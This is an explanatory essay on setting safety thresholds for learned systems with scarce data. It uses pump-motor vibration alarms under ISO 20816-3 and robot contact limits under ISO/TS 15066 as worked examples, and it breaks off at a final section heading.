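# Setting safety thresholds for learned systems from external standards when data is scarce

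## Why safety thresholds are borrowed when data is scarce

A safety threshold is a value at which a machine must warn someone, slow down or stop. Engineers prefer to set thresholds from past failures, but a new machine has no failure history. The problem is worse for learned systems, whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from fitting data, because the data needed to set the threshold would come from the accidents it is meant to prevent. Designers therefore tend to start from an external standard, which is a limit or target that a standards body, regulator or profession has set without using the system's own data. They add a margin, run the system, and revise the threshold as evidence comes in.

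Suppose a contractor bolts a vibration sensor to the bearing housing of a new pump in a water-treatment works. The sensor is connected to a learned monitor, a program that will gradually build a model of how this pump vibrates at each speed and load. The monitor has no data on failures of this pump or any other, but the operator still has to enter an alarm limit today, because the monitor won't raise an alarm if the field is blank.

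The operator needs two numbers, which people often confuse. The first is an action threshold, in the units the sensor measures, such as millimetres per second for the pump or newtons for a robot arm. The second is a reliability target, the highest acceptable rate of dangerous failure for the monitor itself, per hour, per mile or per demand (an occasion when the monitor is needed). An example is "no more than one missed bearing failure in a hundred". Both numbers matter because a well-chosen alarm limit is useless if the sensor has fallen off its mount, and a monitor that never breaks down will still miss faults if the limit is too high.

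### What a short record can prove

Start with the reliability target. Suppose each trial carries the same probability *p* of a dangerous failure, independently of the rest. The chance of getting through *n* trials with no failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. How large could *p* be before a clean record of that length became surprising? If "surprising" means a chance of 5%, the answer solves

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

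Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 100 such trials, the rule gives a bound of 3%, and the exact equation gives 2.95%.

Now set a target of one dangerous failure per million hours and count each hour as a trial. The rule calls for about 3 million failure-free hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a single unit would need 342 years. A hundred units would get there in about three and a half, provided that they really are alike and that nobody changes the software in the meantime, which is an awkward proviso for a system that goes on learning. A single failure along the way raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. What the operator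 will actually have after a month is 720 clean hours, and those are compatible with a dangerous failure every ten days. (Bayesian methods, which combine the count with earlier evidence, can shorten the wait if the earlier evidence is good.)

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) is a white paper from a working group that included Airbus, Renault and the French railways. It points out that counting failures works for components that engineers can test repeatedly on a large scale, but is intractable for rare or unique events. For those, assessors build up a probability from component failure rates and from assumptions about how one failure leads to another. As far as the group knows, classical assessments don't quantify the uncertainty of the result. Instead, assessors deliberately bias the estimate towards pessimism, limit the claim to foreseeable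 conditions, analyse the same system in several different ways, and keep revising their assessments after incidents and accidents.

Setting the action threshold can take hundreds or thousands of healthy readings, although these start accumulating from the first minute. One common method puts the alarm at the 99th percentile of normal behaviour, the value that only one healthy reading in a hundred exceeds. The operator needs enough readings that the largest is likely to be at least that high. The probability that all *n* independent readings fall below the 99th percentile is 0.99^*n*. Keeping this to no more than 0.05 requires *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, so 299 readings. This is the same equation as before, with *p* = 0.01. With 30 readings, the chance of having reached the 99th percentile is only 26%. The 99.9th percentile requires 2,995 readings.

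Readings taken within a few minutes of each other are far from independent. A sensor that samples every second collects 299 readings in five minutes, but five minutes on a Monday afternoon cover only one speed, one load and one water temperature. If conditions vary mainly from day to day, the effective sample size is closer to one reading a day, and collecting 299 independent readings takes ten months.

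Even with enough healthy readings to estimate the 99th percentile of a pump's vibration, the operator still lacks information needed to set a safety threshold. A healthy pump will exceed that percentile one time in a hundred, which at one reading an hour means about 88 false alarms a year. Healthy readings also don't show at what level damage begins, however many the operator collects. The bearing might withstand three times its usual vibration for years. Or the contractor might have misaligned the pump when installing it, in which case the vibration is already damaging it and the monitor is learning the fault as normal.

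### Where the numbers in standards come from

Some limits in standards are measurements of effects on bodies or materials. A laboratory loads a steel bar until it yields, or presses on a volunteer's forearm until it hurts, and records the value. These limits transfer well to learned systems because steel yields at the same load whatever software controls the machine.

Other thresholds come from surveys of past practice. A committee gathers readings from machines that have run acceptably and sets the threshold near the top of their range. This method is inexpensive and realistic, but the threshold reflects what an industry has tolerated, and harm may begin well above it or somewhat below it.

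The remaining source is tolerable risk. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, defines it as the level of risk that is socially acceptable in a given context. The same aircraft, for example, has a different tolerable risk in commercial service than in a war. Someone has to choose the figure, and the British case shows how.

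In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE's more general *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* followed in 2001 and sorts risks into three bands. A risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year is unacceptable for workers, apart from fairly exceptional groups. For members of the public on whom others impose a risk, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable for anyone. Risks between these limits are tolerable under certain conditions.

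According to Risktec, a risk consultancy, HSE chose 1 in 1,000 as its tolerable-risk figure because it was close to the risk that high-risk groups already ran. The figure therefore indirectly reflects past practice. HSE also treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. That limit comes from studies of one place, the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk ministers judged just tolerable after improvements and a discussion in Parliament.

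HSE calls its tolerable-risk figures guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite". Construction workers in 1999/2000, for example, had a risk of death of about 1 in 21,000 a year, some twenty times lower than the limit. Other authorities set different limits. Water Power Magazine compared several criteria for tolerable loss of life, which range from 1 in 1,000 a year for dam failures in Canada to 1 in a million for new facilities in the Netherlands. A tolerable-risk figure reflects a political decision, so a designer who borrows one should know who made that decision.

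In Britain, the binding requirement beneath the figures is employers' duty under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The courts interpreted that phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, equates it with keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under that test, an operator must adopt a sensible precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The guidance mentions a suggested upper ratio of cost to benefit of ten to one for risks close to the intolerable line, and values a statistical life at about £1.65 million in 2008 money. A measure expected to save a tenth of a life is therefore worth about £165,000, and a company might have to spend up to £1.65 million on it if the risk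 is near that line.

Under the same guidance, controls "must implement authoritative good practice irrespective of situation based risk estimates", so the new pump's operator cannot use a month of clean data to argue for controls below the standard. HSE also wants regulators to check whether established good practice has gone out of date, with a view to raising the standard as knowledge and technology improve.

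IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, turns tolerable risk into a target for a machine. It grades safety functions by integrity level, from 1 (least demanding) to 4. The National Academies suggest traffic lights as an example of level 1 and fly-by-wire flight controls as an example of level 4. The last column below applies the rule of three to the least strict failure rate in each level's band for continuous operation, for a single unit.

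| Integrity level | Function rarely called on: dangerous failures per demand | Function in constant use: dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free running needed to show it by counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 342 years |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

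For a safety function that is rarely needed, Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* works backwards to the required safety integrity level from how often the function is needed and how often society will accept the accident. Suppose the pressure in a vessel would rise out of control once in five years, and one explosion in 10,000 years is tolerable. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which puts it at level 3.

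The software company itemis explains that the figures in the table apply only to random hardware failures, such as a relay that wears out. Nobody can assign a meaningful probability to a mistake in a specification or a program, so IEC 61508 sets requirements at each level for how engineers develop the product. A learned model does not fit neatly into either part of this scheme. Delseny and colleagues observe that its errors are partly random and partly systematic, while the software rules in the car industry's equivalent standard address only systematic errors. They conclude that current software design standards do not apply to software with learned components.

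### Safety factors and their counterpart in machine learning

Designers rarely use a borrowed limit without adding a reserve. Structural engineers have long kept a reserve between the load a part can bear and the load they plan for it to carry. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) gives the two usual ways to express this reserve. The safety factor is the largest load that does not cause failure divided by the planned load, and the safety margin is the difference between the two loads. A cable that holds 10 tonnes in a crane rated for 2 tonnes has a safety factor of 5 and a safety margin of 8 tonnes.

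The reserve covers what the designer does not know. Varshney and Alemzadeh call this ignorance epistemic uncertainty and separate it from risk in the strict sense, where the odds are known but the outcome is not. Ordinary machine learning deals with risk. It picks the model with the smallest average error over the training examples, and that average does not measure how the model performs under conditions that produced no examples, or at a site that differs from the one where the examples came from. In those cases, the output depends on the assumptions built into the type of model.

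Their version of the safety factor attacks this directly. Let θ stand for the unknown, for instance which kind of site the system will end up in. Let *R*(*h*, θ) be the expected loss of model *h* at that site, and *R*\*(θ) the lowest loss any model could achieve there if θ were known. The designer then picks the *h* that keeps the worst case small, measured either as a ratio or as a difference:

max over θ of *R*(*h*, θ) / *R*\*(θ), or max over θ of (*R*(*h*, θ) − *R*\*(θ))

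The ratio of a model's error rate to the achievable rate can rank sites differently from the difference between the two rates. Suppose a model errs 2% of the time at clean sites, where 1% is achievable, and 15% of the time at dusty sites, where 10% is achievable. The clean sites are worse by the ratio (2 against 1.5), but the dusty sites are worse by the difference (five percentage points against one).

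The analogy is good but limited. A cable maker can find the breaking load by pulling cables apart. Nobody can do the same for θ, because the designer has to list the possible sites in advance, and the reserve covers only those sites.

Another familiar precaution, having the model hand over to a person when its confidence falls below a threshold, is also least trustworthy where data is scarce. Classifiers usually measure uncertainty by how close a case lies to the boundary between two categories. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that this distance means little in regions without training examples, and recommend that a person examine every case with a rare combination of features.

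### Learned components against existing targets

Learned components are far from meeting the targets in the table. The National Academies say that a 5% error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, counts as excellent, while safety engineers expect critical subsystems to have failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The Academies judge this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

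The comparison is only approximate, because one figure is errors per image and the other is what the table calls dangerous failures per hour. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a 5% error rate means 1,800 misread images an hour, most of them harmless and many of them the same mistake repeated. Converting one figure into the other requires a model of the whole vehicle. The conclusion still holds, because a classifier fifty times better, wrong on one image in a thousand, would still make 36 mistakes an hour, and safety would still depend on how the rest of the system handled them.

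Thomas Dietterich, a member of the committee, told Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average accuracy, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case. Training a model for low average error tends to improve its accuracy in common situations at the expense of rare ones, which are often the dangerous ones. The committee's remedy is to set separate accuracy requirements for separate scenarios. Even so, the National Academies describe choosing an accuracy target as a trade-off among the cost of collecting data, the errors that remain and the cost of handling those errors elsewhere in the design, and this trade-off does not by itself yield a safe number.

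Delseny and colleagues suggest deciding what to do about the gap by comparing the model's uncertainty with the acceptable risk for the system. If the uncertainty is far below the acceptable risk, engineers can apply the existing standards and focus on ordinary engineering faults. If the two are of similar size, engineers have to control both together. If the uncertainty is far above the acceptable risk, more careful engineering of the model won't be enough, and the designers must add an independent safeguard that screens out its errors. By the National Academies' figures, a vision system in a car belongs in the last group.

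Such a safeguard is often a safety filter, a simple and checkable component that overrides the learned component's action when it would break a limit. The filter's limit needs a value on the first day, so the problem of setting a threshold with scarce data remains.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a newer document on functional safety and AI systems, sets no mandatory threshold because it is a technical report, a type of ISO document that informs and imposes no requirements. The National Academies cite it for the view that learned components need a more specialised approach than established safety processes provide. They add that the ISO/IEC committee responsible for AI standards acknowledges that many current safety standards do not directly address machine learning, and that some standards for particular fields forbid certain uses of it.

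The car industry has gone further with ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. It covers AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, and its stated purpose is to help manufacturers build a convincing claim for "the absence of unreasonable risk". That claim is the conclusion of a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The contents list of ISO's 172-page final draft includes about a page on "Metrics, measurements and threshold design" and another on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. The first is in the chapter on deriving safety requirements, so the manufacturer works out the threshold for its own function. A page could hardly hold limits for every AI function in every kind of road vehicle, and the scope also suggests that the document gives a method for arriving at a threshold and defending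 it. ISO already lists this first edition as due for revision.

The AI standards mostly describe how to justify a threshold, but the number itself still has to come from the older standards of each field. For the pump, those are the limits engineers wrote for vibrating machinery.

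## Vibration alarms on new machines

Engineers judge most industrial machines by how fast their bearing housings shake. The usual measure is root-mean-square velocity in millimetres per second, a kind of average that gives extra weight to larger swings. ISO publishes limits for it in numbered parts, one for each family of machines. The ISO 10816 series covered vibration on housings and other parts that do not rotate, and ISO 7919 covered vibration of the shaft. ISO is merging the two, part by part, into one series, ISO 20816, which began with *Mechanical vibration* (2016). All the parts share that main title, so they are easier to tell apart by number.

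Pumps have their own standard, ISO 10816-7, so the worked example here is the large electric motor that drives the pump. ISO 20816-3, the standard for general industrial machinery, covers the motor if a flexible coupling joins it to the pump.

### Zones A to D

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Mechanical Vibration* (2024) reproduces ISO 20816-3 in full. It sorts vibration into four zones. Newly commissioned machines normally fall in zone A, and machines in zone B can run for years without restriction. A machine in zone C may run for a limited period, until there is a suitable opportunity to repair it. Vibration in zone D is normally severe enough to cause damage. The boundaries, in millimetres per second, depend on the machine's size and on how stiffly its foundation holds it:

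| Machine | Support | A/B | B/C | C/D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (above 15 and up to 300 kW) | Rigid | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Medium (above 15 and up to 300 kW) | Flexible | 2.3 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| Large (above 300 kW) | Rigid | 2.3 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| Large (above 300 kW) | Flexible | 3.5 | 7.1 | 11.0 |

These numbers mostly record past practice. ISO's *Mechanical vibration* (2009), the part for large steam turbines (ISO 10816-2), lists earlier standards, a survey from when the series began, and feedback from the committee's experts as the sources of its boundaries. Manufacturers and users supplied the data, which had "a significant spread". ISO claims only that the values rule out gross deficiencies and unrealistic requirements. ISO's *Mechanical vibration* (1995), the general part that opened the series, calls its boundary values "interim".

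The boundaries in the table appear to be rounded. The twelve boundaries use only seven different values, and the C/D boundary is about 1.6 times the B/C boundary in every row. Damage is unlikely to follow such a regular pattern across machines of different sizes and mountings, so the committee probably fitted its data to a common scale.

The limits are set on velocity because field experience going back to T. C. Rathbone's work in the 1930s suggested that vibration of equal velocity is about equally severe at any frequency between 10 and 1,000 Hz, so one limit can be used for both fast and slow machines. The rule fails at low speeds, because a part that vibrates at frequency *f* with velocity *v* moves a distance of *v*/(2π*f*). At 4.5 mm/s, it moves 57 micrometres at 12.5 Hz but 358 micrometres at 2 Hz, which may be too much for an oil pipe attached to the housing. ISO 20816-3 therefore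 adds limits on displacement and advises against using the velocity limits below 2 Hz.

### The first alarm and the revised alarm

ISO distinguishes alarms from trips. The machine can keep running after an alarm while someone finds out why the vibration changed, but after a trip the operator must immediately reduce the vibration or shut the machine down.

For a new steam turbine with no baseline (a normal value measured on that particular machine), ISO recommends setting the alarm at the B/C boundary. ISO 20816-3 gives no such number for other machines, so the operator starts from experience with similar machines or from the acceptance value agreed between the supplier and purchaser. Historically, acceptance values have not normally exceeded 1.25 times the A/B boundary, a limit of 2.9 mm/s for a large motor on a rigid foundation.

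Once the motor has run long enough to show a steady baseline *b*, the operator must reset the alarm. With *B* as the B/C boundary, the recommendations in ISO 20816-3 amount to

alarm = the smaller of *b* + 0.25*B* and 1.25*B*

For the motor, *B* is 4.5 mm/s, so the margin is 1.1 and the cap is 5.6. Suppose the operator used the turbine rule to set the first alarm at 4.5. If the motor's vibration settles at 1.5, the revised alarm is 2.6, much tighter than the first. If it settles at 4.0, the revised alarm is 5.1, which is looser than the first and inside zone C. The cap takes effect only when the baseline is above the B/C boundary, where ISO considers the machine unsatisfactory for continuous running.

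Because the margin is a fixed amount, it allows a larger percentage increase on a smooth machine than on a rough one. The smooth motor's vibration can rise by 75% before the alarm sounds, and the rough one's by only 28%. ISO gives the length of the baseline period only as "a period of time", but it specifies that the operator should compare readings taken at the same place and at about the same speed and load.

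Under a separate criterion, a rise or fall in vibration of more than 25% of the B/C boundary counts as significant, particularly if it is sudden, and the operator has to investigate it. An alarm set above the baseline would not detect a fall.

### Why the trip limit does not follow the baseline

A baseline shows what is normal for one machine, and a departure from it is a good reason to look for a fault. The trip limit depends on how much force the bearings and shaft can bear, and a history of running roughly doesn't make a motor stronger. If operators set trip limits from baselines, their roughest machines would run closest to destruction before tripping. ISO 20816-3 therefore bases the trip limit on the machine's mechanical integrity and calls for similar values across machines of similar design. The standard gives no exact figure, because designs differ, but recommends at most 1.25 times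 the C/D boundary, which is 8.9 mm/s for the motor.

The link to damage is clearest for the shaft. *Mechanical vibration* (ISO 7919-2, 2009), the shaft-vibration companion to the turbine standard, states as a basic assumption for safe operation that the rotating shaft must not touch the stationary parts. ISO 20816-3 puts the C/D boundary for shaft movement at 13,200/√*n* micrometres, where *n* is the speed in revolutions per minute, which gives 241 micrometres at 3,000 revolutions per minute. In a bearing with only 200 micrometres of clearance, the shaft would hit metal before it reached zone D. ISO recommends lowering the boundary in such cases, for example to 0.7 times the clearance, or 140 micrometres here. The clearance therefore takes precedence over the figure drawn from experience. ISO offers the factor of 0.7 only as an illustration and leaves the supplier and purchaser to agree on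 their own.

### Giving a learned detector its limit

A single overall vibration reading can hide a fault. A growing crack in a rotor changes the vibration at multiples of the running speed, but these changes may be too small to noticeably affect the total. For this reason, an engineer at Baker Hughes' subsidiary Bently Nevada calls the usefulness of standards for condition monitoring "very limited" in *Condition Monitoring Alarm Levels* (2022), though he thinks they work well for acceptance tests and often for trips (automatic shutdowns). His employer sells monitoring systems, but ISO also recommends tracking individual frequencies for long-term monitoring.

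Learned detectors can use the whole signal. When there are no examples of failure to train on, they learn what healthy signals look like. A common type is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a signal and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained only on healthy data rebuilds healthy signals well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of the error serves as the anomaly score. The engineer sets the limit near the top of the range of scores collected during healthy running.

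Engineers differ widely on where to set the alarm limit. *Assesing the Viability of Unsupervised Learning with Autoencoders for Predictive Maintenance* (2026), a study of helicopter engines, used the 85th percentile of healthy training data, which leaves about 15% of those points above the limit. *Diagnostic Digital Twin for Anomaly Detection in Floating Offshore Wind Energy* (2024) set the limit at 1.2 times the largest fault-free deviation on record.

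A strict percentile threshold can still produce many false alarms. *Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Early Identification of Drill Jamming* (2026) used the 99.5th percentile and tested each drill with a model trained on the others. The detector caught all 17 drills that reached critical wear, but it also gave warnings on 8 of them during their stable phase. The study defends this as cautious because an early warning leads only to an inspection. That is reasonable for a drill, but less so for a motor that the operator must stop and open up to inspect.

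These limits all come from healthy readings, so the number of faults they will miss is unknown. *Spectrogram-Based CNN Autoencoder for One-Class Anomaly Detection in Machining Vibration Signals* (2026) concludes that the threshold needs careful tuning to balance false alarms against missed detections, but a new machine has no fault data to tune it with.

The score itself may also fail to separate faulty machines from healthy ones under new conditions. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2* (2025) reports results for two simple reference detectors from a contest on detecting faults from machine sounds. Each was tested under the conditions that supplied most of the training data and again under changed conditions. The measure was how often a faulty recording scored higher than a healthy one, so guessing would give 50%. One detector's result fell from 65% to 50% for gearboxes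 and from 71% to 39% for fans, but rose from 64% to 67% for valves. Contestants were meant to improve on these detectors, but no choice of threshold will help where a detector's scores are no better than guesses.

### Fixed and learned limits compared

*AI-Powered Machine Learning Approaches for Fault Diagnosis in Industrial Pumps* (2025) compared the fixed 5.0 mm/s vibration limit that field engineers used with an adaptive limit of 1.64 mm/s computed from the data. The fixed limit flagged no readings and the adaptive one flagged 37. The study treats these as early deviations, but the count alone doesn't show whether they were early faults or harmless variation, so more alarms are not evidence of a better limit.

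Alnegheimish, He and colleagues (2025), in *M²AD*, had a better test: ten months of data from 130 machines at two Amazon warehouses, along with the maintenance work orders. Amazon's existing alarms combined ISO vibration limits with statistical ones. The learned detector predicts each sensor's next reading and converts the prediction error into a *p*-value, the probability of an error at least that extreme on a healthy machine. It then combines the sensors into one score,

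*S* = −2 Σ λ*ₖ* ln *pₖ*

where λ*ₖ* is the weight of sensor *k*. The textbook way to set a limit on *S* assumes that the sensors are independent, but sensors on one machine tend to rise and fall together. Alnegheimish and colleagues instead fitted a curve (a gamma distribution) to the scores from the training period and took the limit from that. On a public set of server faults, this scored 0.913 on F1, a measure that balances false alarms against missed faults and has a maximum of 1. With the textbook limit, the same model scored 0.258. A crude fixed limit of four standard deviations scored 0.745, so a badly calibrated learned limit was much worse than a simple one.

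The researchers counted a warehouse alarm as correct if it came one to seven days before a work order for unplanned downtime:

| Site | Existing alarms that were false | Learned detector's alarms that were false | Work orders the learned detector missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81% | 65% | 83% |
| B | 77% | 73% | 55% |

The learned detector had a smaller share of false alarms at both sites, but most of its alarms were still false and it missed more than half the work orders. The comparison also favours the learned detector because it had more data. The existing alarms used only vibration sensors, while the learned detector also used temperature, motor current and, for about half the machines, throughput and availability. Including the throughput and availability data cut false alarms on those machines by 16.5% at Site A and 12% at Site B, so some of the improvement comes from the extra information,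 and a simpler method with the same data might have improved too.

Work orders are also an imperfect record of faults. A warning that led a technician to fix a machine during a planned stop would count as false. The share of false alarms also depends on the scoring window. When Alnegheimish and colleagues accepted any detection within a seven-day window, the detector's share of false alarms at Site A fell from 65% to 40%.

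### When the baseline is already faulty

Both ISO's rule and the learned detectors depend on the machine being healthy while the baseline forms. Baker Hughes explicitly requires this for alarms based on a first reading. Alnegheimish and colleagues assumed that their training data was free of anomalies. The wind-turbine study made the same assumption after removing data from known faults and from periods when the turbine was warming up again. The study used one year of data from one turbine and acknowledges that a fault can show up months before a failure.

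Suppose the contractor misaligned the motor, and it vibrates at 4.0 mm/s from the first day. ISO's formula would put the alarm at 5.1 mm/s. The motor's own data can't show that 4.0 is high, but new machines normally fall in ISO's zone A, below 2.3 mm/s, and a typical acceptance limit would be no higher than 2.9. The operator should find out why this motor is at 4.0 before letting the monitor learn from it. Comparing the reading with the zones won't catch a fault that barely raises overall vibration, such as an early crack.

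Replacing a part gives another check. *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance* (2026) followed a rotary valve in a dairy plant, using a detector configured with an expected anomaly rate of 4%. On one axis, the detector flagged 249 readings from the worn valve and 6 from its replacement. On another, the count fell from 48 to 8 with the new valve, but rose to 37 after three months. The study calls this increase slight, but it brought the count most of the way back to the worn valve's level, and an operator would want to know why before using those three months as a baseline.

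A baseline can also gradually become unreliable. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) keeps a separate alarm threshold for each operating condition and lets it follow gradual drift in the healthy scores, while excluding large jumps. This suits a motor whose load keeps changing, but slow wear also looks like gradual drift. If a motor's vibration starts at 1.5 mm/s and rises 1% every week, ISO's alarm, set at 2.6 mm/s from the original baseline, sounds after about 56 weeks. If the operator measures a new baseline every month, the alarm level keeps rising ahead of the vibration, and the alarm doesn't sound until the vibration reaches the cap of 5.6 mm/s, after about 133 weeks. ISO does tell operators to revise the alarm when the baseline changes, but its example is a machine that has just been overhauled, so the reason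 for the new value is known.

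## Contact limits for robots that work beside people

Engineers need limits on how hard a collaborative robot may strike or squeeze a person, because these robots work without the fences that surround ordinary industrial robots and will sometimes touch someone. Unlike the vibration limits, these limits can be based on direct measurements of pain.

ISO's safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, covered robots working beside people in 2011. It required that contact not cause injury, but gave no figure for force. Committee member Dave Smith of Honda Canada recalls in *ISO/TS 15066 Explained* (2016), a guide from the equipment supplier Robotiq, that writing the collaborative sections was "almost like writing science fiction" because the committee knew so little about the robots that were coming.

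In 2016, ISO added the figures in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification, which has less authority than a full standard. It describes four ways for people and robots to share a workspace, and two of them matter here. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down or stops before anyone can reach it. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch people as long as force and pressure stay below limits that vary by body part.

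### Where the first limits came from

The best-founded limits come from a research project of the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) at the University of Mainz. Zimmermann (2024), in *Occupational Safety in Collaborative Robot Applications*, dates the project to 2011–2014, and DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes the method. Vacuum mattresses and similar supports held about 100 volunteers still while a machine pressed a rounded square plunger, 14 mm across, against 29 points on the body. The force rose by 2 to 5 newtons a second, and the volunteers pushed a button when the pressure became painful. The study produced about 9,000 usable measurements.

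Pain thresholds vary widely between people. ISO set its limits at the 75th percentile of the thresholds at each body point, according to *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019), a report from the Fraunhofer IFF research institute. A contact exactly at the limit therefore hurts three people in four, because their thresholds are lower. A limit that spared nearly everyone would have to be near the bottom of the range, for example at the 5th percentile.

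The Mainz plunger was small and pressed slowly, so the study could not supply every limit that ISO needed. ISO limits both pressure, which is the main cause of pain from a small or angular surface, and total force, which is the main cause from a broad, blunt one. It also separates sustained contact, such as clamping a hand against a table, from brief contact that lasts less than half a second. It set the limits for brief contact at least twice as high as those for sustained contact. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* explains that the insurer's own institute had taken its first reference limits from searches of the literature and injury databases. Behrens and Pliske call most of the 2016 limits provisional, because the committee had no complete set of verified values when it published them.

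The doubling has to account for a large difference in timing. The Mainz machine increased force by 2 to 5 newtons a second, so it took 28 to 70 seconds to reach 140 newtons. In a later impact trial, *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024), the force peaked after roughly 30 to 40 milliseconds.

### Why the limit is pain

Nobody can rule out a collision when a person and a robot share a workspace in normal use, so DGUV says the effects of any collision should be low and tolerable. Its criterion is either the onset of pain or the onset of injury (swelling or a minor bruise), depending on the collision risk in the application.

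Researchers can also measure pain in healthy volunteers without harming them, which is hardly possible with injury. But the physicians who advised Fraunhofer ruled out any test on the neck muscle, because nerves that control vital functions run close to it, so Behrens and Pliske estimated the neck's limits from those of the jaw muscle.

The safety margin is the gap between the force that causes pain and the force that causes injury. For blunt contact, studies on volunteers suggest that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the pain threshold. The results of the 2024 trial are consistent with this. A pendulum struck 37 young men on the upper arm and thigh, a little faster each time, until they felt pain. Across 148 tests, the researchers found no bruises and saw reddened skin only twice, both times from a wedge-shaped impactor.

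*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) cites a laboratory study by Kirschner and colleagues, which found that ISO's limits were too high to prevent skin damage when a sharp or edged object clamps a person. Fitting a robot with a sharper tool can therefore remove its whole safety margin.

Researchers also disagree about whether every limit on ISO's list marks the onset of pain. Behrens and Pliske describe the whole list that way, but *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* treats the force limits for impacts as marking the onset of injury. If that is right, those limits leave little or no margin before injury.

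### From a force limit to a speed limit

An engineer can set a robot's speed in advance, but the contact force arises only when the robot hits someone. ISO therefore uses a simple model to convert the force limit into a speed limit. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) derive this model step by step in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. It treats the robot as a mass *m*ᵣ moving at speed *v*, the body part as a mass *m*ₕ at rest, and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness *k*.

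On contact, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up until both move at the same speed, which conservation of momentum puts at *v m*ᵣ/(*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ). At that moment the spring is at its shortest and the force peaks. The kinetic energy lost up to then is

½μ*v*², where μ = *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ/(*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ)

Physicists call μ the reduced mass. The lost energy is now in the spring, and a spring of stiffness *k* under a force *F* holds *F*²/(2*k*). Setting the two equal gives the speed at which the peak force just reaches *F*:

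*v* = *F*/√(μ*k*)

Suppose a robot has an effective mass of 12 kg and a limit of 280 N for brief contact. If a person's hand has a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm, the reduced mass is 0.57 kg and the speed limit is 1.35 m/s. If the chest has a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 N/mm, the reduced mass is 9.2 kg and the speed limit is 0.58 m/s. The speed limit is higher for the hand, even though the hand is stiffer, because the hand is so light that the robot knocks it aside.

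ISO's derivation assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies don't rebound. Zanella and colleagues show that the formula holds without this assumption, because the force peaks before any rebound starts. Their other objections affect the speed limit more.

One concerns clamping. A hand pressed against a table can't move aside, so its mass is in effect infinite and μ rises to the robot's full 12 kg:

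| Body part | Speed at which force reaches 280 N, free to recoil | Same, clamped |
|---|---|---|
| Hand | 1.35 m/s | 0.30 m/s |
| Chest | 0.58 m/s | 0.51 m/s |

A hand that is free to move can tolerate contact with a faster robot than a clamped hand can. According to Zanella and colleagues, ISO/TS 15066 sets a lower force limit for sustained contact but leaves μ unchanged. They recommend using the formula for clamped contact wherever the person can't recoil.

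They also question ISO's estimate of the robot's effective mass, which is half the mass of the moving parts plus the payload. For a robot with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load, the estimate is 12 kg. The true effective mass depends on the arm's posture and the direction of impact. The estimate is often too high, which reduces productivity, but in some postures it is too low and lets the robot move too fast. If the true effective mass were 20 kg, the speed limit for contact with the chest would be 0.48 m/s instead of 0.58 m/s, while the limit for a free hand would hardly change.

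ISO chose cautious values for the masses of body parts. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but ISO counts it as 2 kg because part of the upper arm moves with it. A thigh weighs about 9.8 kg, but ISO counts it as 75 kg, the weight of the whole body, because a standing person can't pull the leg away. For the 12 kg robot, using 75 kg instead of 9.8 kg lowers the permitted speed at the thigh by about 28%.

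Designers can recover some speed by measuring the contact area. Zanella and colleagues calculate that doubling the area from 1 to 2 cm² doubles the permitted force and speed. This holds only while pressure is the stricter of the two limits. Behrens and Pliske write that the permitted force grows in proportion to the area until it reaches the limit for blunt contact.

### A shield for a learned controller

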